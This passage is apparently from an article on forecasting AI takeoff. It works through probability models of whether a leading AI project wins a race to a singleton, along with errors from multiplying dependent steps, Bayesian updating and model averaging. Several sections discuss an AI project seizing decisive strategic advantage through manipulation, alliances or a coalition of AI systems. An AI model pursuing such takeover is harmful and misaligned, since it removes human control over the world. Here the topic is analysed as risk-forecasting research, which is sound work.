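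Suppose AI fully automates AI research, and the takeoff that follows lasts three months with probability 20%, one year with probability 40% or five years with probability 40%. The leader's lead has an exponential distribution with an average of four months, so the chance that the leader finishes before its nearest rival begins is e^(−D/4) for a takeoff of D months. A leader that finishes first gains lasting dominance half the time. The probability of a singleton won by a race is then

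½ × (0.2 × 47% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.00003%) ≈ 6%

If the average lead is 12 months instead of four, the three percentages become 78%, 37% and 0.7%, and the answer rises to 15%.

Powers could also form a singleton by agreement. Suppose this happens in 10% of the cases in which nobody wins the race. The table shows the expected outcomes of 10,000 such takeoffs with an average lead of four months.

| Length of takeoff | Singleton won by a race | Singleton by agreement | No singleton | Total |
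|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 472 | 153 | 1,375 | 2,000 |
| 1 year | 100 | 390 | 3,510 | 4,000 |
| 5 years | 0 | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| All | 572 | 943 | 8,485 | 10,000 |

The total probability of a singleton is about 15%, and more than half of it comes from agreements. If the chance of an agreement were 2% instead of 10%, the total would fall to about 8%. About four-fifths of the race winners come from three-month takeoffs, although only a fifth of takeoffs are that short.

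These figures assume that a takeoff happens. To forecast for a particular date, the modeller would also need the probability that a takeoff starts early enough to finish by then. If that probability were 60% regardless of how long the takeoff lasts, the 6% would become about 3%.

### Speed and lead together

The example uses the same distribution of leads for every takeoff speed, but speed and lead probably have common causes. A sudden breakthrough that one company keeps secret could produce both a short takeoff and a long lead. If the average lead is instead ten months in a three-month takeoff, three months in a one-year takeoff and two months in a five-year takeoff, the overall average is still four months, but the probability of a singleton won by a race rises from 6% to 8%.

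Faster takeoffs could instead come with shorter leads. If laboratories learn quickly from each other, as in Burtsev's example of two that can accelerate only together, the exchange of ideas both speeds up progress and shortens leads. With average leads of two, four and five months, in the same order, the overall average is again four months, but the probability falls to 3%. A modeller therefore has to explain *why* a takeoff would be fast before deciding how long the leads will be.

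### Multiplying steps that depend on each other

A more general mistake is to multiply the separate probabilities of steps that tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a scenario has two steps and a modeller gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying them gives 25%. But perhaps both steps depend on something the modeller doesn't know, such as how much research AI can do without extra experiments. If each step has a 90% chance when AI can do a lot and a 10% chance when it can do little, and the two cases are equally likely, the probability of both steps is

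½ × (90% × 90%) + ½ × (10% × 10%) = 41%

With six steps of this kind, simple multiplication gives 1.6% and the correct answer is 27%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the general rule for two uncertain quantities:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how strongly the quantities move together. In the two-step example, the averages multiply to 25% and the covariance adds 16 percentage points. The MTAIR team's model leaves out the covariance between its six steps, although the team thinks it is probably not zero.

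Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Dependence is hard to include because the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten. Nobody has data on most of these correlations, so adding them all could introduce more uncertainty than it removes. One practical solution is to use few parameters and model only the strongest shared causes.

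*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies a long list of conditional probabilities. It discusses two ways this method can mislead, one of which is using unconditional probabilities by mistake. For example, the paper assumes that being on track for transformative AI raises the risk of disruption from war and regulation but lowers the risk from natural pandemics. An estimate that ignored this condition could be too high or too low.

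The other danger is overlooking alternative routes to the same outcome. If a power could become dominant through a race, a merger or economic growth, and each route independently had a 10% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 27%. A modeller who multiplied the steps of the race correctly but left out the other two routes would report 10%.

The result can also depend on whether a modeller reports a mean or a median. Suppose the two steps are independent, but each probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as with two fixed probabilities of 50%, but their median is 9%. When the MTAIR team added this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, the median fell to about 0.75% while the mean hardly changed. The probability of a catastrophe is the mean, so the lower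 median doesn't make one less likely. If the team had instead listed six things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, the same uncertainty would have lowered the median probability of avoiding one, and a catastrophe would have looked more likely.

### Dominance without finishing first

In the worked example, a leader can win only if its lead is longer than the whole takeoff. This can understate the chance of dominance, because a leader whose progress is accelerating may be far enough ahead to strike before its own takeoff is complete, even if its rival's takeoff has already begun.

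*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, which covers MTAIR's network for decisive strategic advantage, has a similar test based on economic output. It compares the size of the leading project's lead with the time that project would need to produce more than half of world output. The team treats the result as a lower bound on the chance of dominance, because the project might need far less than half. Hitler gained control of Germany mainly by manipulating its politics, Napoleon built up his Grande Armée while he was conquering Europe, and investors have taken over companies with borrowed money. An AI project might use manipulation or alliances in similar ways.

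These examples show that a small group can take control of a much larger organisation, but none of these groups took over the world, and other states eventually defeated both Hitler and Napoleon. MTAIR's network therefore allows for a very wide range of possible thresholds, and for the possibility that governments or other AI systems prevent any project from gaining so much power. It also allows for several AI systems gaining the advantage as a coalition.

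Suppose that, in the worked example, a leader that doesn't finish first still becomes dominant 10% of the time. The probability of a singleton won by a race then rises from 6% to 15%, the same increase that tripling the average lead produces. The 10% is as much a guess as the other inputs, but leaving this route out means assuming its probability is zero.

### Updating on a new measurement

Bayes' rule shows how a forecaster should revise these probabilities when new evidence arrives. For each possible takeoff length, the forecaster multiplies its previous probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that length were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

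Suppose an evaluator finds that a leading company's rate of progress has doubled, as METR estimated for Anthropic. The table's probabilities for such a finding are invented.

| Length of takeoff | Probability before | Chance of the finding | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 60% | 12% | 43% |
| 1 year | 40% | 30% | 12% | 43% |
| 5 years | 40% | 10% | 4% | 14% |

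The products add up to 28%, so the forecaster divides each by 0.28. With an average lead of four months, the probability of a singleton won by a race rises from 6% to 11%.

The size of the update depends on how much more likely the finding is before a fast takeoff than before a slow one. If it were equally likely in all three cases, the probabilities wouldn't change. The finding might also affect the lead, since a company that has just doubled its speed will probably pull further ahead unless its rivals have done the same.

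A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. If the company published the data behind the evaluator's finding and the forecaster treated the data as a second independent result, the probability would rise to 16%. The publication should change the forecast only to the extent that it reveals something new or makes the original finding more reliable.

### Averaging over rival models

Bayes' rule can also revise the weights on whole models. Meteorologists combine weather models this way, giving more weight to those that have predicted the weather well. Jackson and colleagues report that such averages have produced well-calibrated forecasts. Takeoff models can't be tested against past takeoffs, so their weights depend mostly on judgement. A modeller can still compare the models on their short-term predictions, such as how much the rate of progress or the lag between developers will change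 in a year. Accurate short-term predictions would support a model's account of the early stages, but not necessarily its prediction of who wins.

For example, three models of the race might give different probabilities of a singleton. The first requires the leader to finish first and gives 6%. The second lets a leader win without finishing first and gives 15%. The third assumes that defence is much easier than attack and gives 1%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the average is about 8%.

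The average hides why the models' estimates differ. Here they differ because the models make different assumptions about what a leader can do to its rivals, so measuring r more accurately would do little to bring the estimates closer. Models that give very different probabilities may still produce the same ranking. If faster copying between developers makes a singleton less likely in several of them, a policymaker can have some confidence in that conclusion without knowing which probability is right.

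MTAIR's interactive model lets users set the weights for individual experts and for "outside view" arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. Participants in one workshop on the model thought the outside view should count as much as the detailed calculation, which would give it more weight than the default. If the calculation gives 9% and the outside view gives 1%, the combined estimate is 5% with equal weights and 7% if the calculation counts three times as much.

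### Reporting a range

A modeller who is unsure of the model's structure can show how the answer changes across several plausible structures. The table shows these changes for the worked example, with the chance of a later agreement fixed at 10%.

| Version | Singleton won by a race | Any singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6% | 15% |
| Short takeoffs come with short leads | 3% | 13% |
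| Short takeoffs come with long leads | 8% | 17% |
| Leader can win 10% of the time without finishing first | 15% | 23% |
| Average lead of 12 months | 15% | 24% |
| Average lead of 12 months, and leader can win without finishing first | 22% | 30% |

The probability of a singleton won by a race is between 3% and 22% in these versions, and depends mainly on the length of the lead and on whether a leader has to finish first. This range covers only the versions in the table, and other plausible assumptions would give results outside it, so it is not a 90% confidence interval.

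Jackson and colleagues suggest that a regulator setting a safety threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper estimate, while someone choosing between policies may only need to know which reduces the risk more. When the evidence is weak, they recommend combining several kinds to get an estimate that is at least the right order of magnitude.

### False precision

Critics can reasonably object that putting numbers on a takeoff makes guesses look like knowledge. Experts in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when data are scarce, because it can make a model very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* discusses a broader scepticism, that an argument with no obvious flaw can still be unreliable because abstract arguments with many steps often turn out to be wrong in unexpected ways.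 The paper suggests that this scepticism helps explain why superforecasters worry less about AI than safety researchers do.

The MTAIR team replies that people rely on assumptions whether or not they write them down, and that others can check and change the assumptions in an explicit model. Its example is a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After analysts built a model that let the parties discuss particular assumptions and goals, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan.

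The inputs to a takeoff model are harder to estimate than those for a decision about an oil platform. Marine biologists can study the life around a platform, and engineers can work out what it would cost to remove, but nobody can observe a takeoff in advance. People using a shared model may also still disagree about its structure. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his six steps at all, so the MTAIR model has no overall estimate from them.

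Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is accurate without comparing it with real outcomes, which the model is meant to help prevent. But modellers can check its short-term predictions, look for mistakes in its equations and see which inputs affect the result. In the worked example, replacing the five-year takeoff with a ten-year one barely changes the chance that someone wins the race. Cutting the probability of a three-month takeoff from 20% to 10%, and dividing the rest equally between the other two lengths, reduces the 6% to 3.5%. The probability of a three-month takeoff therefore matters much more to a dispute about the 6% than the length of the slow takeoffs.
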